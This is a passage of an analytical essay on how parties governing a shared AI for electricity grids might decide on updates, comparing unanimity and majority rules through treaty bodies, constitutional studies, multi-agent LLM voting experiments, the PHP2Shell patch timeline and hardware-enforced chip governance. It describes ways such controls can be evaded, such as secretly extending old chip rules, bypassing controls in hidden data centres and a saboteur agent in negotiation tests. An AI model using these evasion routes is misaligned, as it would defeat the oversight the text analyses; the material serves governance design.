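In its early years, the satellite organisation Intelsat limited delay in an unusual way. If its members could not agree unanimously on a major question, the United States needed the support of others holding 12.5 per cent of the votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. After 60 days, 8.5 per cent was enough for budgets, contracts and launches, and the United States could get that without any Europeans. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch and argue about it, but not block it permanently. The parties governing a shared AI could use the same rule for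 fixes that become more urgent with time, although a proposer who knows that the threshold will fall has less reason to offer concessions before it does.

In the early 1990s, some members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) held out against new commitments. The largest trading powers got around them much as the Americans had got around their own holdouts in 1787, by withdrawing from GATT and founding the World Trade Organization (WTO). Everyone else had to follow or lose GATT's benefits. Smaller members complained, with some reason, that they had been coerced. When a few members matter far more than the rest, a universal veto protects the small members only until the large ones prefer to start again without them.

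The World Trade Organization decided most things by consensus, but it reversed the rule for trade disputes, so that a ruling took effect unless every member opposed it. This worked until the United States began to block the appointment of appeal judges, which still needed consensus. By December 2019 the appeals body had too few judges to hear a case. The operators of a shared AI could make the same mistake if they protected a safety board's decisions from vetoes but not appointments to the board.

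### Where consensus has worked

In 1995, the members of the weapons convention agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in war. Few armies yet relied on such lasers, so few governments had much to lose. By May 2026, 111 countries had joined the protocol containing the ban.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises 38 mostly rich countries, decides by unanimity. According to Forethought, it still moves quickly on policy because its members mostly want the same things. Agreement is also easier because the OECD mainly issues recommendations.

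ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, is a closer parallel to a shared AI, since China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building a single machine together. Votes are weighted by contribution, but the budget, the choice of director and changes in cost sharing require unanimity. The partners have kept the project going through years of hostility between some of them. It is many years late, though faulty parts and the difficulty of the engineering explain much of the delay.

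Other bodies decide by consensus but can vote if they need to. The World Bank and the IMF rarely take formal votes. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, allows a two-thirds majority to tighten existing limits on chemicals if efforts at consensus fail, but the parties have made these adjustments by consensus. A country that could be outvoted has less to gain from refusing, so these bodies provide little evidence of whether members would agree if each of them could block a decision.

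Forethought summarises a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations. Delegates whose organisation decided by consensus tended to rate that organisation as worse at solving problems. These ratings are opinions, but they are based on first-hand experience of the meetings.

### Whether the written threshold matters

The cases so far suggest that strict rules prevent change. Political scientists have tested this on national constitutions, which vary widely in how hard they are to amend, but their findings conflict.

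Donald Lutz (1994), in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, compared the constitutions of American states and about thirty countries. He scored each amendment procedure by the approvals it required and found that constitutions with harder procedures had fewer amendments per year, while longer constitutions had more. He also argued that when a long-lived constitution has few amendments, judges probably change its meaning instead. The United States has passed only 27 amendments since 1789, and its courts have reinterpreted the text many times. If nine operators could hardly ever amend their AI's rules, the power to change them would pass to whoever interprets them, which might be the engineers or the AI itself.

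In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton asked whether habit explains how often countries amend their constitutions better than procedure does. They use "amendment culture" to mean a country's shared attitude to changing its constitution, and measure it by how often the country amended its previous one. This measure predicted the amendment rate better than the formal difficulty of the procedure, which had little detectable effect. But a country may keep the same procedure in a new constitution, in which case the earlier amendment rate partly reflects the procedure as well as the culture.

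George Tsebelis's *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022) offers a way to reconcile the findings. A strict procedure prevents frequent amendment, but a loose one doesn't guarantee it, since people may be content with their constitution. Countries with strict rules should therefore all have low amendment rates, while countries with loose rules should range from low to high. Tsebelis finds this pattern among democracies. Averaging such data can hide the effect of strict rules.

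This account seems the most convincing of the three, and it fits the consensus bodies too. A low threshold would not by itself make the operators update their AI, and a high one does no harm while they agree. But no national constitution gives every citizen or every party a veto, so none of the three studies covers a universal veto. A new consortium also has no amendment culture to soften a strict rule. It might build one by scheduling routine revisions early, before anything contentious comes up.

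### Which bodies choose unanimity

Organisations pick their own voting rules, which makes any comparison between them unreliable. In data on about 300 organisations, summarised by Forethought, Daniel Blake and Autumn Payton found that small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to choose unanimity. Small groups agree more easily under any rule. Governments that discuss security have more to fear from each other, and might not join an organisation without a veto.

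Comparing average pass rates can mislead when organisations choose their own voting rules. Suppose that 50 of 100 organisations have members who broadly agree, and these pass 90 per cent of proposals under either rule. The other 50 are divided and pass 60 per cent under majority rule but only 30 per cent under unanimity. If 40 of the harmonious organisations choose unanimity and 40 of the divided ones choose majority rule, the average pass rate is 78 per cent under unanimity and 66 per cent under majority rule. Unanimity looks better, although no organisation passes more proposals under it. If the divided organisations were instead the ones that chose unanimity, the comparison would exaggerate how much unanimity lowers pass rates.

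The famous failures of universal vetoes are a biased sample. Historians remember the import duty that Rhode Island blocked, but they have no record of harmful proposals that were never made because they would have been vetoed.

Comparing the same members before and after a rule change avoids some of these problems. Heiner Schulz and Thomas König (2000) found in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* that EU proposals passed faster where governments could decide by qualified majority. This comparison is still imperfect, because governments first gave up their vetoes on the subjects where they expected to lose least.

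## What happened when parties voted on edits to a shared model

Institutions choose their own voting rules, but a researcher running a trial can change only the rule and keep the parties and proposals the same. Very few such trials involve a shared AI. In the closest one, simulated companies voted on edits to a single small model. In the others, AI agents voted on plans or answers.

### Three companies and one rule

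*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, by the consultant John O'Hare, considers several companies that use the same published rule, such as one that decides which electronic parts are safe to fly on a spacecraft. Each company has private test records showing that the rule is wrong for some parts, but none wants to give those records to competitors. O'Hare writes the rule into a small neural network that makes exactly the same decisions, and the companies correct the rule by proposing edits to the network.

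In a pilot, three simulated companies with partly overlapping knowledge voted on edits to a shared model, each judging the edits by its own records. The companies could not negotiate or pay each other, so the pilot can show how votes go wrong when companies have incomplete or faulty data, but not how often a company would hold out for money. The data were synthetic, and the network in O'Hare's main tests has only 79 adjustable numbers, while a large language model has billions.

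### What a majority let through

Under a two-of-three rule, an edit that harmed one company passed with the votes of the two it did not affect. Those two had nothing to gain from the edit, unlike the self-serving majorities that Buchanan and Tullock worried about.

Two companies also got opposite corrections passed in turn, so the model switched back and forth and kept whichever edit came last. A majority threshold is meant to prevent this unless a voter changes sides. Here the third company presumably voted for both corrections, which it could do if neither contradicted its records. Counting only votes backed by test results would have stopped both edits, but would also stop good edits that only one company has evidence for.

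### What a veto blocked and what it missed

When some of the records contained errors, unanimity let a mistaken company block the correct fix in 32 of 200 random cases (16 per cent). If the two companies voting on another company's fix were equally likely to make this mistake, and did so independently, each wrongly vetoed the fix in about 8 per cent of cases. At that rate, mistaken vetoes from eight voters would block about half of all correct fixes, or fewer if the voters had similar data.

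The unanimity rule also failed to stop a harmful edit. Two companies had records that supported conflicting limits, and the only limit all three companies would accept fell in a range where one of them had no data, so that company saw nothing wrong and approved it. The edit broke as many cases as it fixed, and one of the cases it broke was real. A veto protects a party only from harm it can detect, so an operator that has tested new weights only on winter data won't know to veto weights that fail in summer.

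Another edit flagged a single reading at a single temperature. It encoded one data point and no general pattern, but it passed every vote because nobody had evidence against it. In a separate test, a company declared a false value for its own exception to the rule, and nobody vetoed it because even the false value was better than no change. The company's decisions were then wrong for 823,770 (0.65 per cent) of its own possible inputs, and nobody else could see these errors.

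### Reading a secret from the votes

Votes based on private records also reveal something about those records. One company estimated another's private limit at 37 by making nine proposals and watching how it voted. The true limit was 38. Nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 512 possibilities, so a company that searches efficiently can learn a lot from a few votes.

Publishing only the vote total did not hide the probed company's vote when the third company had no data on the question. If the third company always approves, any change in the total must come from the probed company. Under unanimity, even publishing only whether the edit passed reveals the probed company's vote, since the edit fails exactly when that company objects. Under a two-of-three rule, the proposer and the third company can pass the edit by themselves, so the result alone does not reveal how the probed company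 voted.

This is a serious problem for grid operators, whose votes could reveal to a curious partner where their networks are weak. Limiting how many proposals each party may make would slow this leak of information. O'Hare suggests a similar limit for a neutral body that tests edits against its own confidential data.

### Vetoes that need confirmation

One remedy in the pilot let a veto stand only if an independent laboratory repeated the disputed measurements and confirmed the objection. This resolved the conflicts, and the companies had to disclose only 1 to 13 records. But the simulation contained the correct answer to every case, and O'Hare used those answers as the laboratory's results, so the laboratory could never be wrong and the remedy was guaranteed to work.

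Real testers make mistakes and may not be neutral. O'Hare notes that laboratories in the space industry sell their testing, so they have an interest in the outcome. For a shared AI, a tester could check whether new weights disrupt one operator's older control equipment by running them on a copy of that equipment. Nobody could yet reliably confirm an objection that the new weights had changed the AI's values. Rejecting unconfirmed vetoes would remove operators' protection where they may need it most, but letting them stand would mean the test achieves little.

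Confirmation doesn't stop holdouts either. An operator that would lose a small amount from an update would pass the test, and could then demand far more than its loss in return for its consent.

O'Hare eventually dropped voting. In the final design, a neutral body checks each edit, and each company's edits affect only the parts it is responsible for. If two companies set limits for the same part, the stricter limit applies. Edits can tighten the published rule but never relax it, so the companies could not correct a published rule that was too strict. The grid operators could copy this design for settings that concern a single grid, but new weights affect all nine grids at once. O'Hare has an interest in the design, as director of a company seeking public funding to develop it.

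### Six AI reviewers and four decision rules

In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), of the Spanish bank Santander, had six AI reviewers judge six proposed methods for keeping a network of computers in agreement even if some of them misbehave. All six proposals had already met a set of basic requirements. Three reviewers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, and each had its own speciality, such as mathematical proof, efficiency or simplicity.

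| Decision rule | Proposals accepted, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Every reviewer must accept, and any can veto | 0 |
| Average score must reach 0.6 | 6 |
| Rule that the reviewers designed | 2 |
| The same rule after one revision | 3 |

Under unanimity, every proposal drew an objection from at least one specialist reviewer. Reviewers who focused on proof objected to the efficient designs, and those who focused on efficiency objected to the designs with clear proofs. They could not discuss or amend the proposals, so this is close to a worst case for unanimity. Something similar could happen if each government sent a delegate told to protect a single interest.

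After seeing this deadlock, the reviewers designed their own rule. It rejects any proposal that leaves a reviewer much worse off than that reviewer's favourite would, and it lowers the required level of support over successive rounds. An objection counts only if it names a specific defect that others can check. It then works as a kind of veto, blocking the proposal until the objector withdraws it or accepts a technical answer.

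Changing this rule required approval from four of the six reviewers, and five approved. If the change had required unanimity, the old rule would have stayed in place.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz ran each rule only once and call the work a feasibility study. They counted how many proposals each rule accepted, which doesn't show whether it accepted the right ones. Averaging looks best in the table, but it would also let five enthusiastic reviewers outweigh one who had found a fatal flaw.

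### Compromises that never reached a vote

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) is the most direct comparison of majority rule and unanimity among AI agents. In each game, GPT-4.1 played three representatives, each told to get the most points for its own group. One representative chose a final plan from a menu, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, every group received a fallback payoff.

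In twelve of the games the groups' interests conflicted, but each menu included one compromise that would benefit everyone. Ali ran each game twice under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 plans passed, and each left some group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, two plans passed, both the compromise. In the other 22 runs under unanimity, the compromise never came to a vote, so the low pass rate was largely due to what the proposers chose to put forward.

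A second experiment, with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, was a closer study of the proposer. Before the proposer chose a plan, the party that stood to lose from the proposer's favourite could request a different one. These are the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer | Party at risk | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan that the party at risk requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan that the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
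| Another possible compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The party at risk vetoed the offer, so everyone got the fallback. That party would look like the obstacle in the voting record, even though it had asked for a plan that was better for all three. The proposer could have offered the other compromise and probably ended up with 57 instead of 41.

In 60 such games under unanimity, the party at risk always requested a plan that would benefit everyone, but only six games ended in agreement. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of agreements rose to 31. Choosing a plan at random would have produced about as many, since two of the four plans benefited everyone. Across both versions, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped every group, and the party at risk vetoed all 83 that would have harmed it.

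The vetoes therefore worked as defenders of unanimity want, but vetoing a plan doesn't bring a better one to a vote. The nine operators could let any party that rejects an update put its own version to a vote. In Ali's games, always voting on the requested plan would have offered a mutual gain all 60 times.

No voter in these games turned down a good offer in the hope of a better one, but each game had only one final offer, so no better one could follow. The groups also had no way to compensate each other. The experiment therefore tests how well agents recognise and propose a fair deal. It does not show whether they would hold out in longer negotiations, as some of the students dividing £20 did.

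### One saboteur among five

Setting the threshold one vote below unanimity should protect a group from a single party that always refuses. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues tested AI agents under such a rule in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026). Five parties negotiated over projects, and each deal needed four votes. One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail.

If the saboteur always votes no, the other four must all agree, so each of them has a veto again. An eight-of-nine rule would have the same weakness. The operators could pass an update despite one bad-faith refusal, but any honest objection in addition to that refusal would block it.

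Agreement rates varied widely by model. Grok-4.1-Fast with reasoning reached a deal in 41.5 per cent of negotiations, while GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning did so in 99.5 per cent. But in about two-thirds of the GPT agreements, at least one party accepted less than it would have got with no deal. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4-Mini still agreed 95.5 per cent of the time, and the share of these deals fell to about 15 per cent. A high agreement rate can therefore mean that parties are accepting deals that leave them worse off.

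The agents could identify the saboteur within a few negotiations, but this raised agreement rates only when Sarker and colleagues also told them how to use what they had learned. With those instructions, agreement rates rose by up to 23 percentage points.

### Agents that agree too rarely or too easily

AI agents can fail to agree even when none of them prefers one outcome to another. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of such agents had to settle on a number, and only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded. The rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen. Most failed runs stalled, and few ended in a wrong agreement. With the better of the two models, warning the agents that some participants might be malicious cut the success rate from 75 to 59 per cent, although none were. Both models were small, and the larger succeeded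 about four times as often as the smaller, so these rates may be a poor guide to current systems.

Conflicting incentives and large groups make full agreement even rarer. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), groups of 36 agents running on open-source models reached consensus in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6 per cent).

AI agents tend to agree too readily on questions with a correct answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared groups of agents with 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken. All members gave the same final answer in 51 per cent of the human groups and 85 per cent of the agent groups.

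The threshold hardly matters when agents agree easily. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), three agents discussed questions from six test sets until enough of them agreed. The average score on each set varied by less than four points whether the rule required a majority, two-thirds or all three to agree. Discussions under these rules took only 1.42 rounds on average. Stricter rules did help on questions that the text didn't answer, presumably because one sceptic could stop the others from inventing an answer.

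The value of a unanimous answer also depends on the size of the models that reach it. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that for models with 30 billion parameters or more, making agents reach a consensus generally worked better than having them vote. For models with 8 billion, voting worked better, because agents under pressure to agree often adopted the first or dominant answer even when it was badly wrong. If the nine operators used AI reviewers to check updates, each reviewer should record its verdict before seeing the others', because otherwise nine approvals might provide little more evidence than one.

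## What the AI does when its governors cannot agree

When a governor vetoes a proposal, the fallback applies. In the earlier example of the refused security fix, the fallback was to keep running the old version with its known hole. Suppose the nine grid operators had instead agreed that the AI shuts down unless all nine approve a version every three months. The same refusal would then take the vulnerable system out of service, and all nine grids would lose its protection against intruders. The safety of a shared AI therefore depends on the fallback as well as on how many governors must agree.

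### Who gains from each fallback

Under unanimity, a party that would do well if talks failed can demand better terms, and the fallback determines which party that is. Suppose three operators must all approve an update that fixes a security hole and is worth 120 a month to the group, to be divided however they agree. Operator A is content with the old version because the hole doesn't affect its equipment. Operator B could work easily enough with the AI in a restricted mode, since it has enough engineers to approve the AI's actions by hand. Operator C could manage without the shared AI because it has its own system for detecting intruders.

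The table uses the earlier bargaining model's assumption that each operator gets what it would have if talks failed, plus a third of the gain from agreement.

| Fallback | A, B and C if talks fail | A, B and C if they agree | Group's loss if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version keeps running | 39, 15, 15 | 56, 32, 32 | 51 |
| Restricted mode | 18, 30, 18 | 36, 48, 36 | 54 |
| Shutdown | 0, 0, 30 | 30, 30, 60 | 90 |

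Each operator prefers a different fallback, so they would have to bargain over the fallback too when they set up the AI. The group loses the most from failed talks if the AI shuts down. If talks failed one time in ten, the group would lose 9 a month on average with a shutdown, compared with 5.1 if the old version kept running. A shutdown is then better for the group only if it cuts the failure rate by more than about 43 per cent. The experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on whether people settle sooner when they lose more from delay.

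A shutdown also makes a veto less useful as protection. Suppose the AI is worth 40 a month to an operator, who would lose 25 if the AI were given permission to disconnect equipment. If the old version keeps running after a veto, the operator can vote no and lose nothing. If a veto shuts the AI down, the operator would lose 40 by voting no, so it accepts the harmful change.

These figures leave out everyone who depends on the grids but has no vote. An attack could black out a city whose residents never agreed to the risk, whether it gets in through a security hole left open or because the AI is off.

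### How quickly a configuration ages

Letting the old version run can be harmful because an AI may become less safe after its governors approve it, even if nobody changes it. An emergency in October 2026 shows how this can happen to software.

The programming language PHP runs on about 70 per cent of websites. In 2024, security researchers found several bugs in it that looked worrying, but the bugs were left unfixed because nobody could exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). In 2026 a team at Calif, working with AI, found a way to use such bugs to break into servers. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small group of maintainers had known of the problem all along. If the nine operators had voted on a fix in 2024, one of them could reasonably have argued that it wasn't worth the trouble.

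The PHP team released its fix on 21 October. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) describes mass activity beginning shortly after the release. Anyone who needed several weeks to approve the fix would have been exposed during that time.

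Even operators that all want a fix need time to test it. Suppose each of the nine takes anywhere from zero to ten days to sign, with every duration equally likely. On average, the fifth signature arrives after five days and the ninth after nine. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority therefore adds four days, even when nobody objects.

Website owners who couldn't install the fix had much the same fallbacks as the operators. They could keep running the old version, switch off some features, or go offline. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collected advice on settings that would reduce the risk by blocking certain uploads. But when somebody suggested that one of these settings might be enough, the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard replied that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP". A restricted mode protects a system only if it turns off the part with the flaw, and its designers can't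 know in advance which part that will be. Security agencies told owners to install the fix or take their systems offline, according to *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026). That is reasonable for most websites, but going offline is more dangerous for a system that guards electricity grids.

Whittaker reports that the feared wave of mass hacks was largely averted, and Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted. Many owners patched or went offline quickly, so the mild outcome doesn't show that waiting would have been safe. Arghire (2026) reports in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that by 23 November a new flaw had reopened the same route of attack. A group that had struggled to agree on the October fix would have had to start again on a second one a month later.

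The rules an AI follows also go out of date. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and a fifth followed on 29 October 2026. These revisions came 103 days apart on average, though one gap lasted eight months.

Several revisions dealt with problems that earlier versions had not covered. When OpenAI released an agent that could act on a user's behalf, it added rules on staying within an agreed task and limiting side effects. Later revisions added guidance on teenagers and on users who show signs of delusion, and the August revision removed advice written for an older kind of model.

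The October revision was broader. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version is built around five values and drops most rules on style. OpenAI admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. So after agreeing on new rules, the governors of a shared AI could still have to agree on new weights before its behaviour changed.

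*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old spec with the new one, which adds a section requiring the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. The new spec also lets users override the rule on limiting side effects, which they formally could not do before, although the practical difference may be small. A cautious government might want the first change and oppose the second. If nine governments had to approve the whole document unanimously, that government's veto would block both changes. They could avoid this by voting on the parts separately, but then a government that had accepted one part in exchange for another might not get the part it wanted.

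One company can easily revise its own rules, so the pace of these revisions doesn't show that each was urgent. Mowshowitz considers the new document similar to the old one overall and notes that its absolute prohibitions are unchanged. The most basic rules of a shared AI could probably also go a year without revision, even if its guidance for particular situations could not.

Some quick changes are mistakes. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had flagged more of its output. In January 2026 the company accidentally reduced how long another model could think at one setting, and took 25 days to fix the error. A unanimity rule would let one party keep such a mistake in place, but the operators could avoid part of this problem by defining the status quo as the last version they all approved, rather than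 the version currently running.

The old version may also disappear. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice before it retired o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. The retirements did not affect developers who build on those models, but a supplier could withdraw the model a shared AI runs on in the same way, leaving the governors with a deadline that none of them had voted for.

### An update rule built into chips

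*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, contains the most detailed published plan for handling disagreement among an AI's governors. It discusses how states might jointly govern the chips that train and run AI. An earlier report in the same series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), describes the hardware. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which can enforce rules about what the chip may do. It could, for example, block the chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model passed safety checks. The power to change these rules could belong to the chip's owner or to a group of states.

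The plan governs chips rather than any one AI's values, but the nine operators could use the same arrangement for a shared system. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, the chips accept an update only if every member of a small group of *approvers* signs it with its own cryptographic key. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and smaller states could act together as one approver.

Aarne and Petrie require every signature so that some states cannot use the rules against others. Under a lower threshold, a majority could slow the kind of chip that one rival relies on, perhaps to force that rival to share its technology. For this reason, they expect major states to insist on a veto. They also acknowledge the counterargument that a large majority might need the power to restrain a state that is becoming too strong.

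Each update also expires, for example after three months. The chip keeps time with its own clock and locks down if it has no valid update when the period ends. This forces everyone to install the current rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), another part of the series, points out that the owner of a chip could otherwise choose not to install new restrictions. A state could even wait until all the others had installed the restrictions and then be the only one still able to do what they forbid. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions might last only a month, because they are likely to contain bugs. Later ones could last longer, unless AI began to change so fast that the rules needed revising more often.

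If the approvers can't agree on a new update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one. Without this provision, any approver could threaten to let everybody's chips lock down and demand large concessions for its signature. The threat would be worst from a state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips, because it could disable its rivals' chips by refusing to sign and keep using its own.

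It is hard to say how many signatures an extension should need. If one is enough, an approver could publicly sign a stricter update, secretly extend the old one, and keep using the old rules in a hidden data centre. If all are needed, any approver can again block the extension and make demands of the rest. With nine approvers, the signatures needed to extend an update and the refusals needed to make it expire always add up to ten, so an extension that needs five signatures takes five refusals to block. In a group of three with majority rule, any two can block an extension and make demands of the third.

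Aarne and Petrie suggest two further protections against secret extensions. Chips could prove which version they are running, though a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver's signing key could be kept in hardware that will not sign two conflicting versions, but this approach still needs research.

This design would not get the nine operators their security fix. When the current version expires, the eight that want the fix still can't install it without the ninth signature. They can only extend the flawed version or let the whole system lock down. They could threaten a lockdown, but a holdout with its own backup system might not mind, and the eight could end up extending the flawed version every three months for years. One party can therefore keep the system out of date, even though it can't switch it off. Lower thresholds for some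 kinds of update would help, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests them for small changes, such as adjusting a number within a range agreed beforehand.

### Who sets the level of safety

Aarne and Petrie warn that under unanimity the most risk-tolerant approver sets the level of safety, since a new restriction passes only when every approver thinks the danger justifies it. The problem tends to get worse as the group grows. Suppose each approver supports a restriction only if the yearly chance of a serious accident exceeds its own limit, and each limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10 per cent. With three approvers, the chance must on average reach 7.5 per cent before all of them agree. With nine, it must on average reach 9 per cent, whereas a majority of five would agree at 5 per cent.

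The warning applies to adding restrictions. When somebody proposes to remove one, the most cautious approver decides, because its signature is the hardest to get. Under unanimity, a system will therefore tend to keep the rules it starts with, whether they are loose or strict. This makes the first configuration unusually important, and the parties have to choose it when they know least about the AI.

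If updates expire and nobody can extend them, a cautious approver can refuse to renew rules it considers too loose, and the chips lock down until the others offer something stricter. Allowing a majority to extend the current rules removes both this power and the opportunity for blackmail. Aarne and Petrie note that some people would consider the power to hold up the system useful, because a minority could use it to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits. A minority that wanted less safety could also use it, if it were able to wait out the lockdown.

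A state that had escaped the controls on its own chips could also veto any update that would close the gap, leaving everyone else bound by the old rules. A majority extension doesn't help, because it only prolongs those rules. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make many important states reject such a scheme. They think it would probably be more stable for states to verify each other's compliance with agreed rules than to have chips enforce them. If one state cheated, the others could drop the restrictions at once. That might start a dangerous race, but no state could use its veto to keep the others bound.

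### Other ways to handle expiry

A group could deliberately accept the hostage problem instead of limiting it. If chips lock down unless every approver signs, AI development continues only while all the major parties consent to it. Aarne and Petrie say the danger that AI might pose to all of humanity could justify this. The obvious drawback is that a dispute over something unrelated could stop every AI system that hospitals, banks or grids depend on. They therefore suggest applying the veto only to chips used for research and development, while chips that run existing systems keep working under fixed limits. This depends on keeping the two uses apart. Engineers may also need the research chips to repair a fault in a running system, so a veto over research could block a safety fix.

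Those fixed limits are an example of a *baseline ruleset*, a stricter set of rules that takes over when the current one expires. It would always allow computations below a certain size, which is why Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. Because the chips would remain useful, the group might not need an extension rule. States might also accept a lower threshold for decisions, since a state that disliked a new ruleset could let it expire and use the baseline. However, the baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware, and a major state would probably still refuse to be shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely. The PHP case also suggests that a baseline nobody can alter would pose the same problem as any old version, because attackers can study it for as long as they like.

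A third possibility is to limit what future rules may contain. If the approvers forbade any rule that singles out one state, they might be willing to give up their vetoes. But somebody would have to write the prohibition precisely enough for a chip to check. If engineers discovered a dangerous fault in a type of chip that only one country used, a sensible restriction on it would also single out that country. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can yet state such limits in reliable technical terms.

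Ensuring that rules can only loosen is easier. One way is to let users choose whether to install each update, since they will accept only those that give them more freedom. This prevents a later majority from imposing abusive restrictions, but it also prevents anyone from adding a restriction in response to new evidence of danger or forcing users to close a security hole. O'Hare's design, which can only tighten rules, has the opposite weakness.

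Aarne and Petrie can imagine one situation that would suit rules that can only be loosened. After a serious accident, governments might agree that advanced AI is dangerous without knowing how dangerous. They could ban all large computations on the new chips, then permit particular kinds as evidence of their safety came in. Even then, the rules might eventually need tightening, because better algorithms could make computations below the original size limit dangerous.

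### When a veto keeps an AI unsafe and when it keeps it safe

The table applies the three fallbacks to four kinds of update, assuming that eight of the nine operators want the update and one refuses.

| Update that one operator refuses | Old version keeps running | Restricted mode | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix for a known security hole | The hole stays open | Attackers can do less, if the mode turns off the flawed part | The hole is out of reach, but the grids lose their protection |
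| New limit, after evidence of a danger | The AI keeps the dangerous freedom | The danger ends, if the mode covers it | The danger ends along with the service |
| New permission to disconnect equipment | The AI never gets the permission | The AI never gets it, but all nine lose some service | The objector may give in to keep the AI |
| Return to an earlier version after a bad update | The bad version stays | The bad version stays, with less room to do harm | The bad version stops along with the service |

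Requiring unanimity does the most damage when the old version keeps running and the danger comes from outside. An operator can refuse the fix for a security hole with little harm to itself if the hole doesn't threaten it or if an attacker has bribed it. The longer it refuses, the more likely somebody is to learn to exploit the hole, as happened with PHP.

New limits fail for a similar reason. Suppose tests show that the AI sometimes misreads a drop in voltage as an attack and could cut off a hospital. Eight operators want a human engineer to confirm every disconnection, but the ninth has no hospitals on the affected lines and doesn't want to pay for the staff. With the old version as the fallback, the AI can keep disconnecting lines without confirmation until the other eight offer to pay. If they had agreed at the start that disputed permissions lapse until everyone renews them, the ninth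 operator would have to persuade the others.

A veto works best against a new permission, such as letting the AI disconnect equipment by itself, as long as the old version keeps running after a refusal. The objector also has to recognise the danger, which one company in O'Hare's pilot did not.

Once a bad update is in place, any one operator can use the same veto to block its removal. To prevent this, the operators could approve each new version for a trial month, after which the previous version returns unless all nine confirm the new one. One refusal would then be enough to undo the change. But this would be the wrong rule for a security fix, because returning to the previous version would restore the vulnerability.

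Ordinary retraining is less clear-cut, because both versions carry risk. Suppose a new version has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious fault, and each month of further testing halves that chance. Keeping the old version adds 1 percentage point of risk in the first month, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, as attackers learn more about it.

| Month of waiting | Risk removed by testing | Risk added by the old version |
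|---|---|---|
| First | 5 points | 1 point |
| Second | 2.5 points | 2 points |
| Third | 1.25 points | 3 points |

An operator that blocks the new version for two months makes all nine operators safer, even if the delay annoys the other eight, but from the third month on the veto makes them less safe.
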